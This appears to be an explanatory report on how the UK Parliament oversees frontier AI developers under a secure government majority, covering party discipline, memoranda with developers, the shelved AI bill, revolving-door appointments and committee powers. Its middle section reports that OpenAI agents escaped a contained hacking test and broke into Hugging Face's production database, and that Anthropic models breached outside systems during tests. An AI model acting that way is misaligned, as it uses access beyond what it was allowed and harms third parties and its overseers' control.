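# Legislative oversight of frontier AI developers under a government with a secure majority

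## What is legislative oversight of an AI developer, and what does a government majority control?

Legislative oversight is what a legislature does to find out about, judge and change the conduct of ministers, public bodies or companies. Its ordinary tools are hearings, questions, debates and reports, and its strongest is new law. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most legislatures can ask such a company what it is doing without the government's help, but they generally need the government to make it stop doing something they object to.

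That dependence matters most under executive dominance, in which a government can normally win any vote in the lower house and controls the house's agenda. The United Kingdom has had such a government since July 2024, when the Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons.

### Two routes to a company

In direct oversight, the legislature questions the company itself. A select committee, which is a cross-party group of members who take evidence on a subject and report on it, invites a developer's executives or writes to them, and publishes what they say. This can produce a good deal of information and some embarrassment, but it cannot impose a legal duty on the developer. In Britain a new legal duty needs an act of Parliament, or regulations that a minister makes under a power in an act (a delegated power). English judges held in *Stockdale v Hansard* (1839) that a resolution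 of the Commons alone could not change the law, and a committee's report has less force than a resolution of the whole House.

In indirect oversight, members press ministers to use the government's existing powers over companies or to ask Parliament for new ones. Most of Westminster's means of scrutiny are directed at ministers. The Commons home page, UK Parliament's *House of Commons*, describes members who scrutinise government policy by putting questions to ministers. UK Parliament's *Lords membership* lists peers' work as scrutinising bills and investigating and questioning the government, and neither description mentions companies.

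Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, scrutinised AI developers indirectly on 4 September 2026 by writing to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the incident meant for the UK's safety framework, what reporting requirements covered such events, and how confident ministers were that developers tested their systems properly before release. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements, which a committee cannot answer for itself by questioning executives.

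Ministers also have little power over AI developers without a statute. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports a speech in which Narayan told developers that "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". With a licensing law, he could have ordered this. He also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers in the announcement. In her reading, incident reporting was only under consideration, and the requirement might apply to operators of essential services that suffer an attack rather than to AI companies.

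Direct oversight can still be useful. A company may change its conduct to avoid a bad hearing, and journalists, investors and foreign regulators can hold it to what its executives say on the record. But the company decides how much to change, and it can later reverse that decision. A rule that binds the developer even when it would prefer not to comply requires legislation, which needs the government's support in a house that the government dominates.

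### Where the idea of executive dominance comes from

The best-known British complaint on this subject is "Elective Dictatorship", a 1976 BBC lecture by Lord Hailsham, a Conservative and former Lord Chancellor. He argued that Parliament's legal powers have no limit, and that in practice the Commons holds them because the House of Lords can delay most bills but cannot finally stop them. The majority party controls the Commons, and the party's leaders, who are the government, control the majority. He concluded that the cabinet therefore has unlimited power, checked by little except its own restraint and the next election. As remedies, he wanted a written constitution and an elected second chamber.

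Hailsham's timing was odd, because the Labour government of 1976 had just lost its tiny majority. It went on to lose many votes and fell in 1979, when it lost a confidence motion by one vote. His lecture therefore describes a government with 400 seats much better than the one he was complaining about. A government needs enough seats to dominate Parliament, because the constitution alone does not give it that power.

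In *Patterns of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Arend Lijphart compared 36 democracies and placed them on a range between two types, majoritarian and consensus. Majoritarian systems concentrate power. One party forms the cabinet, the cabinet dominates the legislature, and the voting system gives the largest party a bigger share of seats than of votes. Consensus systems spread power through coalitions, proportional elections and a legislature that can refuse the cabinet. Lijphart treated the UK as a model case of the majoritarian type. His main measure of executive dominance was how long cabinets last, which is rather weak, since a cabinet may last because it keeps giving way to its members.

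The electoral part of his argument is easier to check. Labour took 33.7% of the vote in 2024 and 63% of the seats, an extreme case of a familiar effect. Brookings' *Back to the future* notes that in 2005 Labour won about 55% of the seats with just over a third of the vote, the lowest share for any winning party until 2024. New Zealand had an especially pure Westminster system until it moved to proportional elections in 1996. Deutschlandfunk's *Endergebnis* (2026) reported that after the election of 7 November 2026 the outgoing coalition held 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. The Labour-led opposition had 58, and a centrist party, Opportunity, had the other 7 and was ready to negotiate with both sides. A party in that position could demand an AI bill in return for its support, but no party in the House of Commons is in such a position.

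### What the majority controls

Everything else a government majority controls depends on party discipline. Whips, the party's managers, tell members how to vote and keep count of who obeys. Their heaviest sanction is to withdraw the whip, which removes a member from the parliamentary party; UK Parliament's *State of the parties* then lists that member as an Independent. Labour's leaders have used this sanction freely. They suspended seven MPs within weeks of the 2024 election, at the end of the debate on the King's Speech. According to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?*, no government's working majority had fallen so early in a parliament since at least 1979. Six of the seven had returned by September 2025. The party later suspended Karl Turner after he spoke out against its plans to limit jury trials.

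Patronage is a gentler way for a government to keep its own members loyal. The law allows up to 95 ministers to sit in the Commons, and convention requires each of them to vote with the government or resign. That leaves governing-party backbenchers, who hold no ministerial post, free to rebel, but a fair number of them would like a post and so have a reason to stay loyal.

The government also controls most of the Commons' timetable. Under the standing orders, government business has precedence at every sitting except for 20 days a session for the opposition parties, 35 for backbenchers' subjects and 13 Fridays for bills from individual members. An opposition MP's bill on frontier AI may therefore never get enough time to pass. The government also decides how long the House may spend on the government's own bills. It does this by motion, and because it has the votes to win, opponents often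 don't contest it. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons*, a record from a site that tracks votes, shows the House agreeing the timetable for a steel nationalisation bill on 21 May 2026 without a recorded vote. When opponents did force a vote on the timetable for the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) on 17 June, the motion passed by 233 to 94. Labour, the governing party, supplied 231 of the 233 votes and would have won by well over a hundred without any other party's help.

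Committee seats follow the balance of the parties in the House of Commons. Labour has 62% of the seats in the House, so it can expect about seven places on a committee of eleven. The same proportions apply in the committees that examine bills line by line, so an amendment that ministers oppose is usually defeated there.

Enforcement comes last. A select committee can order a witness to attend, but the whole House must vote to punish a witness who defies the order. A majority that does not want a confrontation with a developer can leave the motion off the agenda without having to defend the developer in public.

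The government cannot, however, stop an opposition member from tabling a question, and a committee chair can open an inquiry or publish a letter without a minister's permission. Onwurah wrote her letter even though she belongs to the governing party.

### How many rebels it takes

Suppose the governing party has a majority of *M* over all other voting members, everyone votes, and the whole opposition votes against. A governing-party member who switches sides takes one vote from the government and gives one to its opponents, so the gap closes by two. One who abstains closes it by one. With *s* members switching and *a* abstaining, the government loses when

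2*s* + *a* > *M*

If nobody abstains, defeat takes half of *M*, rounded down, plus one. If nobody switches, it takes *M* + 1.

For the Commons, *M* is smaller than the number of seats but larger than the raw majority, because some members never vote. The Institute for Government counted 404 Labour MPs on 24 August 2026. One is a deputy speaker, who does not vote, which leaves 403. Of the other 246 members, ten do not vote: the Speaker, two Conservative deputy speakers and the seven MPs of Sinn Féin, an Irish republican party that refuses its seats at Westminster. That leaves 236, so the working majority is 167.

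| Labour MPs who switch | Labour MPs who abstain | Votes for the government | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0 | 320 | 319 | Government wins by 1 |
| 84 | 0 | 319 | 320 | Government loses by 1 |
| 0 | 167 | 236 | 236 | Tie |
| 0 | 168 | 235 | 236 | Government loses by 1 |
| 40 | 88 | 275 | 276 | Government loses by 1 |

The Institute gives 83 as the number of rebels needed, but on its own figures 83 would produce a tie, so the number should be 84. The Speaker breaks a tie, by convention voting to leave a bill as it stands or to let debate continue. If 95 of the 403 are ministers, 84 rebels would be more than a quarter of the rest.

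The government's majority has hardly shrunk since the election, going from 181 to 166 by June 2026. Earlier, when it was 163, PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* found that it was still larger than any post-war prime minister had held, apart from Tony Blair in his first two parliaments.

The formula also overstates the opposition's voting strength, because opposition parties seldom all turn up and vote the same way. On 17 November 2026 the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill passed the Commons by 290 to 94. Fourteen Labour MPs voted against it, as Quinn reported in *Mahmood's immigration crackdown clears Commons despite Labour backbench rebellion*, so at most 80 of the 236 members from outside the party did. The margin was 196, well above the working majority.

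But backbenchers had already changed that bill. More than 100 MPs wrote to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, threatening to vote against it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s House of Commons passes controversial immigration Bill*. Their votes would have been enough to defeat it if they were all Labour members and the opposition had joined them. Earlier in November, before anyone voted, Mahmood responded to the threat by letting care workers who had arrived before May 2025 and earned at least £25,000 still settle after five years, instead of the fifteen originally planned. The backbencher Neil Duncan-Jordan then proposed an amendment to extend the exemption to more skilled workers, but it lost by 368 to 44.

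In "Modes of Executive-Legislative Relations" (1976), the political scientist Anthony King argued that ministers have several different relationships with members of parliament, so the picture of "Parliament against the government" is misleading. In the opposition mode, ministers face parties that want their jobs. This relationship is the noisiest, and ministers concede least in it because they do not need those parties' votes. In the intra-party mode, they face their own backbenchers, whose votes they do need, and most of the bargaining happens in private. In the cross-party mode, members of different parties act together as legislators with a shared interest in a subject. King found this mode strong in West German committees and weak in Britain.

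King's distinction suggests looking for pressure on a government with 403 votes first among its own members and then in select committees. Backbenchers put pressure on ministers only if they want something that ministers do not. A hundred Labour MPs disagreed with the Home Secretary about care workers, whom many of those MPs presumably meet in their constituencies. There may be no similar disagreement between backbenchers and ministers about rules for AI developers.

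### The house the government does not control

No party has a majority in the upper chamber, the House of Lords, whose members are unelected and mostly hold their seats for life. On 26 November 2026 Labour had 232 of 796 sitting members, or 29%, compared with 62% in the Commons. The Conservatives had 246, and 154 were Crossbenchers, who belong to no party. UK Parliament notes that the Crossbenchers have no whip system. Party members in the Lords also face less discipline than MPs do, according to its history of life peerages.

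A government can therefore lose a vote in the Lords even if none of its own peers rebel. On 27 April 2026, peers defeated it by 316 to 165 on the UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026), and 184 of the 316 were Conservatives. Such a defeat sends the question back to the Commons and begins or prolongs the exchange between the houses known as ping-pong, in which the Commons has the stronger position.

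The government has some say over who sits in the House of Lords. Its legislation ended the right of hereditary peers to sit from 29 April 2026. The House of Lords Library counted 85 of them in March, including 44 Conservatives, 31 Crossbenchers and only four Labour peers. But the government reduced the effect by giving life peerages to 29 former hereditary members, many of them Conservatives or Crossbenchers. Labour's numbers have also grown, from 216 in June to 232 in November. To give Labour more than half of the seats in a House of 796, however, a prime minister would have to add 333 Labour peers and nobody else. In practice, the government's Commons majority does not give it control of the Lords, although the Lords' powers are limited.

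### Patrols, alarms and the attack on Hugging Face

Even a legislature that is free to act has to learn that something has gone wrong. In "Congressional Oversight Overlooked" (1984), an article about how the United States Congress oversees government agencies, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of finding out. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they respond when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that sensible legislators prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on conduct that turns out to be fine. With fire alarms, other people do the monitoring, and legislators hear about harms that voters care about.

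The argument also applies to AI developers, but it relies on people noticing problems and reporting them. This is a large difficulty because outsiders see very little of what happens inside a developer before it releases a model. That leaves victims, employees who speak up, and the company itself to report problems.

The nearest thing the UK has to a patrol is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. ITPro reported in autumn 2026 that major US developers had again given AISI access to models before release. This access was voluntary, since AISI is not a regulator and has no power to demand a model or delay a launch. AISI is also part of the executive, so Parliament learns of its findings when its staff publish them or a minister passes them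 on.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, raised the alarm itself on 16 July 2026, when it disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills that was supposed to keep them contained. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instruction. OpenAI set this out in its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). The agents had reached Hugging Face's production database, which holds the live data behind its service. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August, which estimated that about 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 of them joined the attack. By then Anthropic had disclosed that some of its own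 models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Onwurah sent her questions to Narayan nine days after METR's report and asked for answers by 18 September.

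## When do a government and AI developers share priorities, and why does it matter?

A government with 403 votes in the Commons could pass a strict law on AI developers within weeks, or refuse to pass one for a whole parliament. Which it does depends on whether ministers, their backbenchers and the developers share priorities, meaning that they agree on the question at hand, such as whether safety rules should be voluntary. Control of the legislature and agreement with the industry are separate conditions, so there are four combinations.

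| | Government and developer agree | Government and developer disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Government can normally win its votes | UK on frontier safety rules, 2025 to autumn 2026 | United States and Anthropic on military uses of AI, early 2026 |
| Government needs other parties' votes | Australia and Anthropic, 2026 | European Union and Meta on a code of practice, 2025 |

Oversight is weakest where a government controls the legislature and agrees with AI developers, as in Britain, because its own backbenchers then have no reason to rebel. The official opposition may not press for binding rules either, since the Conservatives' AI white paper of March 2023, published when they were in office, relied on existing regulators rather than a new law. Members who want binding rules can still argue for them in speeches, but no group with enough votes to force a change has a reason to do so.

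A government with a secure majority is much more dangerous to a company when the two disagree, because it can act quickly and with little opposition. The best recent example is American, though it fits imperfectly. Early in 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. Field's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* describes a weeks-long conflict that led to a blacklist and a lawsuit. The administration was using its power as a customer, so it needed no new law. The dispute was also limited to one company and one issue, since the administration still agreed with most developers that regulation should be light.

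In a memorandum of 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic declared that they "share a positive vision for the potential of AI". But the governing Labor Party has no majority in the Senate, so less enthusiastic senators can set up an inquiry or hold up a bill.

The European Union is the closest fit for the fourth combination, although the European Commission is not quite a government. The Commission has no reliable majority in the European Parliament and must bargain for every law. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. The code was voluntary, but the AI Act it supports was already law and still applied to Meta. A weak executive can therefore end up with stronger rules than a dominant one if enough of the people it bargains with want them.

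### Three memoranda and a trade deal

The British government put much of its agreement with developers in writing. On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). They agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue Anthropic's research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. They also hoped to collaborate on scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

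OpenAI's agreement followed on 21 July 2025 and is vaguer. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the department agreed to look for uses of advanced AI in government and business, and for ways to deliver the government's plans for AI infrastructure. They also agreed to improve understanding of security risks. The memorandum uses "may" for most of the specific items, including a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

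The agreement with Google DeepMind is the most concrete. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December and signed by Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, runs for 36 months. Google DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and British scientists priority access to its research tools. It also said it would seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and would explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with DSIT.

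All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and the government did not promise in any of them to refrain from regulating. Each has a clause meant to keep it separate from decisions about public contracts, but the developers were also becoming government suppliers. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic describes this work as building on its memorandum. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* notes that OpenAI's models already ran several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. The government was therefore a customer and research partner of the companies it had said it would regulate.

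Parliament had no vote on these agreements. The government must lay treaties before both houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but this rule does not cover non-binding memoranda, which are not treaties. Members could do little more than read the agreements after publication and ask questions about them.

The government made a broader agreement of the same kind with the United States on 18 September 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on the Technology Prosperity Deal, the two governments said they intended to cooperate on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Their aims for AI included "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and promoting exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. They also planned for AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to exchange staff and work towards best practice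 in measuring what models can do. The agreement is not binding, and either government can leave by giving notice. Google DeepMind agreed to support the deal's goals in its own memorandum three months later.

"Pro-innovation" is vague enough to cover a modest safety law, but a minister who had just signed up to it with the Trump administration would have found a strict law hard to explain. Investment was also at stake. City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services* put the private investment behind the deal at £31 billion, and DSIT (2025) credited the deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of commitments in November alone. Those are pledges, and some of the companies would presumably have invested anyway. Within a week of DSIT's claim, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal because of wider trade disputes.

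### The bill that nobody introduced

Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, as quoted in IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The commitment had already softened by July 2024, when the King read out the new government's programme in Parliament. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models, as quoted in Edwards and Bond's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

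Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to keep in step with the new Trump administration, and by June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The session ended in spring 2026 without either version. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included no AI bill, an absence that Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) calls conspicuous. It instead addressed AI through a Regulating for Growth Bill, intended to create "sandboxes" in which businesses can test new products, including AI, in real-world settings under controlled conditions.

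A week later an MP asked ministers what they were doing to ensure companies developed AI responsibly. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, named AISI, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". This kind of regulation puts the duties on the bank, hospital or employer that uses a model and largely spares the company that trained it, which is roughly the opposite of what Labour promised in 2024.

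The same sentence of the manifesto also pledged to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament did in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That offence applies to the people who make the images and places very little burden on frontier developers. Ministers dropped the pledge that would have burdened developers. The comparison is imperfect, because a criminal offence is easier to add to an existing bill than a new system of regulation.

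The government could drop a planned bill without a vote. MPs can amend a bad bill and peers can send it back, but neither house can do much about a bill that the government never introduces.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Several people who had shaped British AI policy went to work for Anthropic. Matt Clifford had the closest connection to the current government. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. According to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*, he also devised then prime minister Keir Starmer's AI action plan, which led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would become its managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. The company described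 his team's purpose as maintaining "productive relationships with governments in every region", according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to stay on as chair of ARIA.

Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later said that they had assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would withdraw from ARIA decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage. Dame Chi Onwurah disagreed in the same letter, published by the House of Commons, in which she asked Narayan about Hugging Face. She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage this way.

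Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. He agreed to remain until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The department tightened the terms for those two months. He now had to withdraw from any decision on the wider AI sector that might indirectly give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. If those terms were necessary for a short handover, it is hard to see why the looser ones were enough in August, when he meant to stay.

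The Business and Trade Committee oversees McDonald's department, and its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, put six questions to the department's secretary of state in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked whether the government would publish its assessments and review its rules on moves between public posts and technology companies. He also complained that the department had not told the committee directly about the resignation.

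Lord Booth-Smith, chief of staff to the last Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, moved more slowly. He left Downing Street in May 2024 and started in Anthropic's external affairs team a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). ACOBA, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, vetted the jobs of former ministers and senior officials until the government abolished it in October 2025. It noted that he had observed a meeting in May 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that he had applied for an advertised post. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), the committee told him not to lobby the UK government, or deal with it at all on Anthropic's behalf, for two years after leaving office. It also told him not to advise the company during that period on government contracts, or on policies in which he had been specifically involved. Anthropic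 agreed and said that other staff would do its lobbying.

Those two years ended around May 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as a member of the House of Lords he must still follow its rule against paid lobbying.

Sunak became a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025 while still an MP, and said he would give the money to charity. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) limited him to advising on strategy, economics and geopolitics. The committee thought any contact he initiated with the government for Anthropic would unavoidably look like lobbying. The company was therefore paying a sitting member of each house, and both could vote on an AI bill as long as they followed the rules on declaring interests.

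All these safeguards deal with what people know and whom they may contact after changing jobs. They do much less about the people still in government, who see a developer hiring their colleagues and may want to stay on good terms with it.

### Capture, conviction or dependence

Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The openDemocracy article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* argues that Clifford's move tightened the "stranglehold" of American technology companies over British politics, because British start-ups would now compete against the man who was meant to champion them.

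The economist George Stigler gave the theory its standard form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). The few companies in an industry each have a lot to gain from favourable rules, so they organise and spend money to get them, while the loss is spread across so many people that most never notice it. Politicians mostly hear from the companies, and respond to them. In Stigler's account, companies usually want regulation because licences and standards keep out competitors. His theory would predict that the biggest AI developers ask for binding rules if smaller rivals would find them harder to meet. British developers have so far had no rules, which is closer to what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture, where an industry weakens regulation rather than turning it against rivals.

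In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a demanding test for anyone who alleges capture. They must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and plausibly caused this shift. Labour's manifesto is a rough substitute for the public interest, and the missing bill shows the shift in policy. The evidence that the industry caused it is thin. The memoranda show that ministers and companies got on well, and the appointments show that Anthropic values people who know how Whitehall works. Neither shows a developer asking ministers to abandon the bill. Booth-Smith and Sunak also came from a government that Labour had defeated, so their jobs are weak evidence of why Labour ministers changed course. Clifford's case is better evidence because he advised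 Starmer.

In the same book the legal scholar James Kwak described a softer version, cultural capture. Officials come to see the world as people in an industry do because they spend time with them and admire them, without anyone asking for a favour. This seems plausible for AI, where much of the expertise is in the companies, but it is very hard to distinguish from ministers honestly agreeing with developers.

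Ministers may agree with AI developers about what matters. Labour made economic growth its first mission in 2024 and won a large majority, and a government that believes AI will bring growth has a legitimate reason to welcome the companies that build it. But Labour's manifesto also promised binding regulation, so the election result cannot justify dropping regulation for the sake of growth. Ministers could still argue that circumstances had changed, especially after Donald Trump's election, but they would be defending a decision made after the general election, without a mandate from voters.

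The government may also have feared losing developers' goodwill, which AISI's testing depends on. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of collaboration, including work on testing frontier models, and new joint research on monitoring chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). A company that resented a new law could answer AISI's requests late or send fewer engineers to help.

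A statute could compel access, which would make goodwill less important. But a company might do only what the law required, or keep its newest models out of Britain, and AISI's researchers would then probably learn less than they do now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had binding duties in the European Union since August 2025, yet the major American developers were still giving AISI early access in autumn 2026, so they evidently do not punish governments for regulation in general. Whether they would react differently to a British law is untested. The *Guardian*'s report about the Trump administration suggests that the government also depends on Washington, which might explain the delay without any pressure from developers.

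The department's internal papers from late 2024 and 2025 would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing these explanations. If ministers feared that AISI would lose access, officials' advice should contain warnings about it. If ministers were following their own views on growth, there should be some analysis of what the bill would cost the economy. If the explanation is capture, there should be company letters or meetings from before the change of policy, and the government should have gone on to use the companies' arguments.

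Ministers' conduct is a second test, and it does not depend on leaks. A minister who cares mainly about growth should sometimes overrule developers, for example by steering public contracts to British start-ups when American companies want them. One who worries about access should be bolder on questions where AISI needs nothing from the company. A captured minister would give way in all of these cases. On the public record, dependence and conviction each explain a good part of what happened and may well have worked together, while the stronger charge of capture remains unproven.

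### Agreement on one question at a time

AI developers disagree with one another about regulation, so a government cannot agree or disagree with them as a group. Meta refused to sign the European code, which put it at odds with its main American rivals. Anthropic publicly supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, before the state adopted it in September 2025. Some developers now ask for binding rules that others resist. A British minister who cites "the industry" as a reason to keep rules voluntary is therefore choosing some companies' views over others'.

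Agreement also varies by subject. A company can welcome the government's plans for data centres but oppose its plans on copyright. Parliament can identify some of these differences by asking companies. City AM reported that in September 2025 the Treasury Committee wrote to technology companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic about AI in financial services. It asked whether they agreed with the financial regulator's decision not to write separate rules for AI, and what they thought of the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a proposal from outside the government. The committee intended to publish the answers. Once a developer has said publicly that it would accept a particular duty, ministers can no longer cite its objections as their reason for not imposing that duty.

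Governments' priorities can also change, sometimes quickly. AI seemed a largely peripheral issue for Andy Burnham when he replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reported that by November he had committed to pushing for major safeguards, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI. He made this commitment with almost the same Commons majority he had in July.

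## Can a parliamentary committee compel an AI developer to appear and produce documents?

A Commons select committee can order almost anyone in the United Kingdom to appear before it or hand over documents, but neither the committee nor the House has a usable way to punish those who refuse. The clerks, who advise MPs on procedure, have known this for years and preferred not to publicise it. *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons* recalls that he and his colleagues strongly discouraged committees from using their formal powers, because one successful act of defiance might have destroyed "the carefully cultivated illusion of omnipotence" for every committee.

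### From an invitation to a vote of the House

A committee starts by inviting a witness, and almost every witness accepts. The invitation has no legal force, though the press sometimes implies otherwise. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" the four companies to a hearing on 13 October 2026, although the committee had only invited them.

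If the witness declines, the committee can make a formal order. Standing Order No. 152, the rule that sets up the committees shadowing each government department, lets them send for "persons, papers and records". Defying such an order is a contempt of parliament, an act that obstructs a house or its committees, but the committee can only report it to the House, not punish it. The House may then order the witness to attend. The Speaker can also issue a warrant. The last warrant for witnesses was in January 1992, for the sons of the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Inside the funny world of ‘contempt of Parliament’*. If the witness still refuses, the House can refer the case to the Committee of Privileges, a group of MPs who investigate contempts but cannot open a case themselves. The House then votes on the group's recommendations.

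Dominic Cummings made the Commons go through nearly all of this. He had directed Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, and in 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted to ask him how the campaign had used data. The committee's chair, the Conservative MP Damian Collins, later said in evidence to the Committee of Privileges for *Select Committees and Contempts* (2021) that, during negotiations, Cummings had wanted a special committee to question him and thought its members should take an oath first.

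| Step | What happened to Cummings | How a government majority can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee invites the witness | He declined | Governing-party members can object, if they hold most of the seats |
| Committee makes a formal order | He refused to attend | The same members can vote against it |
| Committee reports the refusal | 5 June 2018 | The same members can vote against it |
| House orders the witness to attend | June 2018; he did not comply | MPs can vote the motion down |
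| House refers the case to the Committee of Privileges | 28 June 2018 | MPs can vote the motion down |
| House votes on the findings | 2 April 2019; it found him in contempt and admonished him | MPs can reject the findings |

The admonition, a formal reprimand, came almost ten months after the committee had reported Cummings, and by then the inquiry he was supposed to help was over. Less than four months later, Boris Johnson became prime minister and made Cummings his chief adviser. Cummings later gave evidence to a different committee for about eight hours, in the recollection of Chris Bryant, the Labour MP who chaired the Committee of Privileges in 2021.

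The House admonished Cummings unanimously, but the government had no majority at the time, and Conservatives held only five of the eleven seats on Collins's committee. Labour can expect a majority on such a committee today, so a formal order to an AI developer would need Labour votes, as would every later step in the House. If the Speaker accepts that a complaint concerns privilege, the motion takes precedence over other business, so ministers cannot always keep it off the agenda. Their majority can still defeat it, perhaps on the grounds that the company had offered a suitable witness of its own choosing.

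Committees have even less power over the government's own papers. They cannot order a department headed by a secretary of state to hand over documents. AISI belongs to such a department, so committees cannot order the release of its unpublished findings about developers' models. The House can demand them through a motion called a humble address, but a majority can also vote that down.

### Why nobody goes to prison

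The Commons last fined somebody in the 1660s and last imprisoned somebody in 1880. In *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege*, Kennon (2018) argued that under modern human rights principles, only legislation with proper safeguards could revive these punishments. Kennon, Evans's predecessor as head of the committees' staff, noted that successive Clerks of the House had given MPs the same advice.

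If the House revived its power to punish, MPs would be accusers and judges in their own case, with no court of appeal above them. The BBC's *Why Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg shouldn't be scared of men in tights* describes the worst case, in which a majority party could demand its opponents' documents and jail them for refusing. Reviving the power would therefore not be a simple gain for oversight, since the government's own side would control it in a House like the present one.

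Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister responsible for Commons business in 2021, told the Committee of Privileges that Parliament had never formally abandoned its power to imprison, and that nobody could know whether the power survived until somebody tested it. But he did not want to use it. He recalled the case of John Junor, a newspaper editor whom the Commons called in to apologise in 1957. He thought it had made the House look "more ridiculous than powerful".

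Lawyers know this and advise their clients accordingly. When the retailer Sir Philip Green refused to give evidence to the Women and Equalities Committee on sexual harassment at work, Bryant understood that his lawyers had told him the choice was his, and that he only had to decide whether attending or staying away would damage his reputation more.

### Witnesses abroad

Even a working punishment would not reach a witness who stayed abroad. Irene Rosenfeld, the American head of Kraft Foods, refused in 2011 to answer MPs' questions about the promises Kraft had made when it took over Cadbury. Kennon points out that nobody could have served an order on her outside the UK, and assumes she avoided visiting.

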